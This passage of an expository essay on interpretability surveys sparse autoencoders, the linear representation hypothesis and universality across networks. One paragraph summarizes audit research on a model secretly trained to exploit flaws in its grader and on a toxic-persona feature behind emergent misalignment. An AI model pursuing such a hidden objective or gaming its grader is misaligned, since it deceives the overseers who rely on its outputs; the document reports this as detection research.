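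No variant has solved every problem, either. TopK did best in this test, and when all the features were equally common it recovered 99.9% of them. But Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depended more on the random seed than older ReLU ones did. Matryoshka, another variant, trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, which should protect general latents from absorption. In the artificial data, it found somewhat more of the moderately common features but fewer of the most common ones.

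### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers often measure a dictionary's completeness by replacing the real activations with its reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts text. The dictionary of 4,096 latents for the one-layer model preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

Such percentages can understate the damage, because they compare the reconstruction with deleting the activations. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, and deleting its residual stream at one layer raises the loss to 10. A dictionary that recovers 98% of the difference still leaves the loss at 3.14. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so a gap of 0.14 can represent a lot of compute.

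In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The dictionary had therefore lost much of what distinguished GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model, although this doesn't mean that 90% of the features were missing.

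In experiments on individual latents, researchers often add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back so that the model behaves normally, as Chanin and colleagues did. This is reasonable for testing one latent, but the model's normal behavior is then little evidence about whether the dictionary is complete, because the part the dictionary leaves unexplained still affects the output.

### Comparison with simpler methods

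If a network has a feature for some concept and the dictionary contains it, the matching latent should detect that concept well. In the first-letter task, no latent did as well as a linear probe fitted to labelled examples.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. The simplest method they tried takes the average activation on text with a concept and subtracts the average on text without it. The resulting direction scored about 0.94 at detecting the concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Latents scored about 0.70 when chosen by their published descriptions and about 0.92 when chosen using labelled examples, so much of the shortfall came from bad descriptions. For steering the model towards a concept, asking for it in the prompt worked best, and latents did poorly.

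*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's attempt to detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen. Probes that used about 20 sparse autoencoder latents fitted the training data but did noticeably worse on new kinds of prompts. Linear probes fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on new kinds of prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results.

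Latents may still be features even if they perform worse than a probe, since the probe is trained on labels for the exact task being tested. The loss of information in the reconstruction is harder to dismiss, because the probes on the original activations and on the reconstruction had the same labels.

The comparison also leaves out the discovery of unknown concepts, the task for which autoencoders seem best suited. A probe can only look for something that a researcher has already thought of. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) argues for using autoencoders this way, and researchers at OpenAI did so in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had trained a model on bad advice in a narrow area and found that it behaved badly in unrelated conversations. They compared latents before and after this training and found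 one associated with a toxic persona. Changing its strength increased or reduced the bad behaviour.

Anthropic tested a similar use in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams had several tools, so their success can't be attributed to autoencoders alone. Even if a latent isn't one of the network's own units, it can be useful in such work as long as it leads to a hypothesis that researchers can test by other means.

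### The atomic-feature theory

Most of these tests check whether dictionaries agree with one another or do well on some task, without predicting how much agreement there should be. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to predict this. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most *K* directions, which they call atoms, from a fixed list of *M*, and that the weights can be recovered from the vector.

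If the inputs use the atoms in enough different combinations, the list is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe every input exactly with a smaller maximum number of active entries, and a dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented vocabulary in which a single word means "tree beside a pavement". The word saves space, but describing a tree by itself then takes a second word to cancel the pavement.

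Real dictionaries are much smaller than the supposed list of atoms, so the more useful result concerns what a small dictionary recovers. Peng and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a good dictionary with *m* entries contains every atom *i* for which

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

Here *p*ᵢ is how often the atom is active, *T*(*m*) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. But the guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

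Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector). One is that latents in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the biggest with 131,072. Another is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents, and between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median share that matched was 1%.

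The third and most surprising prediction is that general latents that disappear through splitting or absorption should return once the dictionary is large enough. The table shows how often the latent for "begins with a" fired on inputs with four beginnings more specific than "a".

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
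| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The medium-sized dictionary has the kind of gaps that Chanin and colleagues found, and the largest has almost none. But the largest dictionary could use 128 latents at a time, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The problem may therefore come more from too strict a limit on active latents than from too small a dictionary.

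This is more optimistic than Chanin and colleagues' conclusion that adjusting size and sparsity isn't enough. The results don't directly conflict, because the two groups studied different kinds of model and used dictionaries of different design and size. The theory also doesn't require most latents to be stable. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents common to two seeds falls as dictionaries grow, but the number can still rise. Their results imply about 14,000 shared latents in a dictionary of 32,768 (42%) and about 39,000 in one of 131,000 (30%), although those figures come from different models.

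An embedding is a model's final output, so no later layer uses it. The tests can show that the same directions recur, but not that a network computes with them. Heap and colleagues' results also leave open how much of the agreement comes from the texts. Testing an embedding model with random weights could help settle this. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next, but their theory would still assume the linear representation hypothesis there.

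## Whether concepts are stored as straight directions

Sparse autoencoders and Peng and colleagues' theory both take it for granted that an activation vector is a sum of fixed directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis, but researchers use the name for other claims too. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed simply assume the hypothesis to justify a tool. At least four claims go by the name:

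1. A linear probe can read a concept from the activations.
2. Adding a vector to the activations changes the model's behaviour as if the concept had changed.
3. Activation vectors are sums of one-dimensional features, each with its own direction.
4. Everything the network represents is like that.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next, though researchers often cite it as if it did.

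### Reading and steering

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made the first two claims precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They worked with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". In the last step of a language model, the probability of a next word *y* after a text *x* is proportional to

exp(*λ*(*x*) · *γ*(*y*))

where *λ*(*x*) is the final activation vector and *γ*(*y*) is the word's own direction. The log of the odds of "queen" over "king" is therefore *λ*(*x*) · (*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)). In the definition that *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates, a concept has a linear representation among the output words if these differences point the same way for every pair, whatever their length. The shared vector then works as a linear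 probe. A steering vector does a different job: adding it to *λ*(*x*) should make the female words more likely and leave unrelated concepts alone.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. For example, the probe and the steering vector for a concept might both be (1, 1). If we double the first coordinate of every activation and adjust the weights that read it so that the model's output stays the same, the steering vector has to become (2, 1) to have the same effect as before, and the probe has to become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors are then 37 degrees apart, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Park, Choe and Veitch dealt with this by defining the causal inner product, a way of measuring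 angles under which the two vectors for a concept match.

In Llama 2 7B they found directions for gender, for translation from English to French and for a country's capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. Directions for concepts that can vary independently were nearly perpendicular, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are too, which weakens this evidence. Lee and colleagues also stress that the theory covers only the last layer, while most interpretability work studies earlier layers. In a later talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch said he had soon stopped trying to decide whether the hypothesis was true and started trying to understand what it means.

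In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished two forms of the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. The weak form says this is true of some or many of a network's features, and the strong form says it is true of all or the vast majority. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought that the weak form had considerable evidence behind it and that the strong form was probably false. Even if the strong form were true, people might not be able to interpret every direction. For example, a direction might hold a counter for some internal loop, which would mean nothing to someone looking only at the model's inputs and outputs.

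### A counterexample that became support

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, yet over 99% of its moves were legal.

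To find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the error rate of linear probes as more than 20% in every layer, compared with as little as 1.7% to 4.6% in the deeper layers for nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer. Li and colleagues also used the nonlinear probes to change the model's moves. The network seemed to have a working model of the board that it didn't store linearly.

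Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. Othello-GPT plays both sides in turn, and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. When they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99% accuracy by the fourth layer, compared with 62–75% for probes for black and white, according to Lee and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues could also control the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer version.

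Linear probes failed on the original labels because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let *s* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *s* × *t* = 1 and white when *s* × *t* = −1. To separate the colours, a linear function *as* + *bt* + *c* would have to be positive in the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative in the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the two black values add up to 2*c*, and so do the two white values, and 2*c* can't be both positive and negative. A network can therefore store *s* and *t* along straight directions while a linear probe for colour fails.

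Researchers often cite this episode in support of the hypothesis, partly because it had looked like a counterexample. It also made the hypothesis harder to test. A failed linear probe may only mean that researchers chose the wrong concept, and if they can always say that, no failed probe will count against linear storage.

### Days of the week on a circle

A better counterexample would be a feature that no relabelling can split into separate directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) defined such features and searched for examples.

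In their definition, a *d*-dimensional feature assigns each input in some set a point in *d*-dimensional space. The feature is reducible if you can rotate and shift that space so that its coordinates split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts. Dog breeds, with one axis per breed, are never active together because each dog has only one breed. Points spread around a circle are irreducible. However you rotate the axes, the coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two values, and both are nonzero for most points.

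Real activations never fit this definition exactly, so the team replaced it with two scores. The first is the minimum information the two axes share across all rotations. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line, which should be low for an irreducible feature.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could describe a circle with a few latents that are active at nearly every point, but the sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover a short stretch. Neighbouring stretches have similar directions. To find candidates, Engels and colleagues therefore clustered latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the result. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Out of 1,000 clusters, these three ranked 9th, 28th and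 15th on a combination of the two scores. For the weekdays, the axes shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation, but 48% of the points fitted inside a band, so the feature is irreducible only to a degree.

A circle suits arithmetic with weekdays. Put Monday at angle zero and space the days evenly:

| Day | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
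| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a circle, or about 103 degrees. Turning that far from Friday leads to 309 degrees, which is Sunday. The same turn works from every day, including Saturday, from which it passes the end of the week and reaches Monday.

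The horizontal axis alone gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish them. Tilting the axis by 13 degrees gives every day its own value, but the days then fall in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, and no single step size along the axis moves every day forward by two. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would keep the days in order, but the network would need an extra rule to get from Sunday back to Monday.

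Engels and colleagues next tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 did very poorly on both tasks even though it has the circles, so finding a shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

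In the two larger models, the team moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. They also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the point's angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle, which suggests a continuous quantity rather than just seven separate points.

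These experiments changed the day that goes into the calculation, so they don't show how the model does the addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents each number as positions on four circles, one for each remainder after dividing by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 14 is at 0 on the first circle, at 4 on the second and third, and at 14 on the last. Neurons in layer 18 add the remainders on each circle separately. Weekday questions go through the same neurons, so this model probably doesn't answer "Friday plus two" by moving around a seven-day circle. Goodfire confirmed the mechanism by steering, but only by enlarging the circles to many times their natural size. It calls its account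 incomplete.

### Helices and line breaks

Numbers keep increasing, but their last digits repeat in a cycle, as weekdays do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition problems on a helix, which combines a circle with a straight axis. On a helix with a period of ten, 3 and 13 have the same angle but different positions along the axis, so the helix stores both a number's last digit and its size.

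In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced a curve like this through a whole calculation. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when a line will end. It must count the characters in the current line, even though it receives tokens rather than letters, then compare the count with the width and check whether the next word fits.

Researchers averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a curve that twisted through six dimensions. A linear probe on an early layer still predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, which by the usual standard would be enough to conclude that the count lies along a straight direction. A probe can score well on such a curve because position along one direction can indicate how far along the curve a point lies, as height does on a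 helix.

A network has good reason to represent character counts along a curve instead of a straight line. On a straight line, 41 and 42 would have almost the same vector, and later layers would have difficulty distinguishing them. Giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would separate them perfectly but take up far too much of the residual stream. A curve in six dimensions separates neighboring counts better than a line does and uses far fewer than 150 dimensions. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at an offset, with the curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the number of characters left on the line falls in a particular range.

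Removing the space that contains the curve harmed the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. Replacing the count in that space with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses structure in the curve that the probe's single direction would have missed.

### Olah's restatement

Engels and colleagues first circulated their results in 2024, and Olah responded that July in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the definition in *Toy Models* had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the second idea, that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity.

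A circle of weekdays can satisfy both. Each day has a ray running out from the centre. Moving outwards along Tuesday's ray makes "Tuesday" stronger, and the day changes only with the angle. The circles in GPT-2 fit this description because their radius reflected intensity, and Mistral's response to the angle does too. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if features did not behave linearly. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense and reject only the claim, made in *Toy Models*, that every feature is one-dimensional.

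The restated hypothesis rules out a code in which size carries the meaning. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found such a code in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a fixed-size memory. The networks had to repeat a sequence, and they stored the token at each position at a different scale. For example, if token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has the direction (0, 1), and the second token is stored at a tenth of the size of the first, then AB becomes (1, 0.1), BA becomes (0.1, 1) and AA becomes (1.1, 0).

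No linear probe can read the second token from these vectors. A probe for "the second token is A" has to score AA above AB, which requires weighting A more than B, but it also has to score BA above AB, which requires the opposite. To recover the sequence, a decoder must find the large token, subtract it and then examine what is left. Scaling the second token up tenfold turns it into a first token instead of making it more intense.

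This is a counterexample to Olah's version as well as the original. It is unclear how much it matters for language models, because a transformer can access earlier tokens through attention and so has less need to compress a whole sequence into one vector.

### Rebuilding curves from separate features

Another way to defend the original picture is to keep one-dimensional features and build the curves out of them. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count in a dictionary of 10 million. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two are active at once. Their sum reproduces the curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks. The researchers conclude that one can describe the count either as a family of separate features or as a position on a curve. An autoencoder can find the separate features without anyone knowing what to look for, but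 they break a simple object into many pieces, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

This argument supports using autoencoders more than it supports the hypothesis that concepts are stored as straight directions. Enough short straight pieces can approximate any curve, so a good approximation doesn't show that the network itself uses those pieces. The best evidence that the pieces aren't arbitrary is that similar ones appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split into several in the larger dictionaries.

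Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how efficiently sparse autoencoders represent concepts that lie along curves. Ideally, the same three latents would reconstruct every point on a curve that occupies three dimensions. The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for concepts such as temperature, colour, years and weekdays. On average, reconstructing a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupied. On the curve for years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. The autoencoders kept the geometry but spread it over many overlapping latents, none of which revealed the shape on its own.

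They also found that latents belonging to the same curve didn't need to have similar directions, although Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by that similarity. Grouping latents by how often they fire together, or avoid firing together, worked better in a comparison on three concepts. It also revealed a curve that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text. Engels and colleagues had wondered why they found so few interpretable shapes, and their grouping method may be part of the reason.

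Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves could also explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds don't match, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces.

### What a successful probe shows

The line-break curve shows that a linear probe can succeed on something other than a straight direction, and a probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Each neuron computes a random nonlinear function of the network's input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function of that input, including the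 one that recovers the original numbers.

The researchers therefore also predicted the activations from the two numbers and measured how much of the variation in the activations this explained. In a network with 1,024 neurons, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation with random weights, 78% after training the network to output the numbers, and 99% when training also penalised large weights. The ordinary probe scored nearly the same in all three cases.

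They then tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawings in which they had chosen the position of every person and animal. A linear probe recovered the positions with an *R*² of 0.88. For the same model with random weights, the *R*² was 0.33, or 0.66 after better tuning of the probe. In the reverse direction, the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's representation and 2% in the random one's. When the researchers applied a probe to drawings in a different style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one. Training clearly made the positions easier to recover, but the ordinary probe score exaggerates how much of the representation is about position.

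The backward test requires much more than the linear representation hypothesis claims, because a few chosen concepts must account for most of the variation in the activations. Under superposition, thousands of features share the space, so even a feature with a perfectly straight direction would explain very little of that variation. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a faithfully stored curve would also score badly. The comparison with random weights and the change of style seem more useful for language models, where nobody has a full list of the concepts to test.

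Neither a probe's success nor its failure settles how a model stores a concept. The failures with colour in Othello and with two features sharing one dimension were both inconclusive. The claim that Othello-GPT stores the board linearly therefore rests more on the experiments in which adding a vector changed the model's moves than on the probe's 99% accuracy.

### Whether the hypothesis can still fail

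Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form is the hardest to refute. If the claim is only that some features are directions, a feature stored in another way doesn't contradict it, and every new model brings new activations to check. The strong form makes a definite prediction, and the circles and helices contradict it if a feature must have a single dimension. In replies to readers, Smith warned that people could rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of a feature vaguer. In a later review of the post, Smith said it should have been written more confidently and that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong".

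The same worry applies to Olah's version. If features can have any number of dimensions, one could call the entire activation vector a single feature with several thousand dimensions. The addition rule would then hold trivially, because there would be no other features to add. Engels and colleagues' version avoids this by requiring many features that each have few dimensions, are rarely active, and are nearly perpendicular to the others.

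With that limit, the hypothesis can be falsified. Copying one feature's contribution from one input into another should have much the same effect whatever else is active, and scaling that contribution should change the feature's strength but not its meaning. The second prediction fails for the recurrent networks. It roughly holds for Mistral's representation of weekdays, but that is one feature in one model, and the hypothesis covers nearly everything a network represents.

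Lee and colleagues would rather drop the general claim and have researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data each time. Results vary enough to justify this. According to their survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose terms often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Such narrow claims are easy to refute, but each provides little evidence about other features or models, and an autoencoder needs an assumption that covers all of them.

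Some of a network's knowledge may not be stored as features at all, linear or otherwise. Smith, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the example of how a knight moves in chess. A network could follow the rule through a collection of circuits and heuristics, without any vector that represents it. A search for that vector would fail, but a search can also fail because it targets the wrong concept, as happened with Othello-GPT.

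## Whether different networks learn the same things

How much of what researchers learn from one network applies to others depends on universality, the extent to which different networks learn the same things. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability without universality to studying anatomy in a world where the anatomies of different species were completely unrelated. They suggested that people in that world might seriously study only humans and a couple of domestic animals.

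In 2020, Olah and colleagues had anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (neurons that compare fine detail with smooth areas) in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, four image classifiers with different designs. But two neurons in different networks can fire on many of the same images and still detect different things, such as fur and a dog's body. Olah and colleagues wrote that to show that a circuit recurs, researchers would need to identify matching features in several layers of several networks and check that the weights between them match too. It was also unclear whether simple visual features were typical in this respect or just the easiest case.

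Later researchers have compared networks at three levels:

- **Algorithms:** whether networks carry out a task by the same steps.
- **Features:** whether they represent the same properties, and perhaps do so with matching neurons.
- **Representations:** whether they treat the same inputs as similar to one another.

Two networks that match at one level may not match at another. For instance, rotating a layer's activations preserves every distance between inputs but can leave no neuron that matches one in the original layer.

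### Adding on a clock

The best evidence on algorithms comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the sums with weekdays and months. On a clock, ten plus three is one. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does such sums, using a method now called the clock algorithm. With 12 numbers, it would add 10 and 3 like this:

1. Place the numbers on a circle, 30 degrees apart. Ten is at 300 degrees and three is at 90.
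2. Add the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the total. The answer 1, at 30 degrees, gets the highest score.

The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine, so it needs two identities to carry out the second step:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

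Both involve multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which an attention layer can do.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a more general algorithm that includes this one. It applies to any finite group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Mathematicians can assign each operation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. For the clock, the matrices are rotations. The network looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. To score a possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when the answer is right, because the matrices then cancel to give the identity matrix.

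Each group has several basic sets of matrices that would work in this scheme, and a network can use any selection of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and found signs of the algorithm in every network. But the sets a network used varied with the seed. Among 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five items, most learned a set that only records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, along with a set of 4-by-4 matrices. Others learned different sets, or more of them. The simplicity of a set only loosely predicted whether a network would learn it.

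Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

### The pizza algorithm

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that even the principles could differ. They studied a transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it always gave both numbers the same weight and couldn't use attention to multiply. It seemed to add numbers in another way:

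1. Place the numbers on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. For 10 and 3, this is (0.25, 0.07), well inside the circle.
3. Find which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. The midpoints for 10 + 3, 12 + 1 and 6 + 7 all lie on one line, at 15 degrees on one side of the centre and 195 on the other. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the position of the answer.
4. Score the possible answers as in the clock algorithm.

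The lines cut the circle into slices, which gives the pizza algorithm its name. To double the angle of a midpoint (*x*, *y*), a network can use absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. The new coordinates are approximately |*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2. In the example they are 0.18 and 0.09, which gives an angle of about 27 degrees, closest to the answer 1.

The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre of the circle, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks therefore use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues' network, which worked with 59 numbers, got 33% of sums right with one circle, 91% with three and 100% with six.

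This weakness also makes the two algorithms distinguishable from the outside. If each step from one number to the next turns by an angle *w*, their scores for an answer *c* to *a* + *b* are

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks the pizza formula's scores as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network only one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In a standard transformer, the correct answer's score did not depend on the distance between the inputs in this way. They then trained networks with varying mixtures of fixed and learned attention, and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose.

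Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work.

### Whether the two algorithms are really different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the whole contrast. They examined what flows into the neurons just after the attention layer. Each neuron there receives roughly the sum of two waves, one for each number:

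cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*)

If the shifts *φ* and *ψ* are equal, the neuron's input depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal, whether attention was fixed or learned. The researchers also examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, a flat disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of related neurons. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

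Networks without attention formed a different shape when they received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together. They kept the two angles separate, on the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. Adding the coordinates in pairs flattens that doughnut into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both shapes as versions of one solution.

Their case against the clock looks good for the networks they studied, but it doesn't remove the difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs, because two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues held the difference between the two inputs constant, the spread in the correct answer's score fell to 17% of its usual size in the pizza network but only to 85% in the clock network.

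Whether these networks use "the same algorithm" also depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both more abstractly, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors the way 12 can be split into 3 and 4, so the networks only approximate this method. One group of neurons responds to about every fourth number, other groups use other spacings, and only the right answer fits all of them. A description this general will fit more networks than one that specifies each step, but it will be less useful for predicting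 what any particular network does.

The way a network learns can change its circuits without changing its algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition with many combinations of optimiser and learning signal. All those that learned to generalise after memorising the training sums used circles to add, and none used the pizza algorithm. These networks received the two numbers side by side, the arrangement in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found doughnuts, so we can infer little about transformers from the absence of the pizza algorithm. Standard training with Adam concentrated the calculation in the equivalent of 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, while giving every neuron a learning signal of equal size spread it over 254. The spread-out circuits withstood random deletion of neurons better, so deleting neurons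 can give different results for two networks with the same algorithm.

### Neurons that recur

Language models have no known algorithm to compare against, but researchers can check whether neurons in one model match those in another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which should be one of the easiest tests of universality. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most. The best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they repeated the search with randomly rotated layers and subtracted the resulting correlations. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the other models, exceeded 0.5.

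In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and higher in the small GPT-2, at 4.2%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but a neuron that matched well in one copy usually matched well in all of them.

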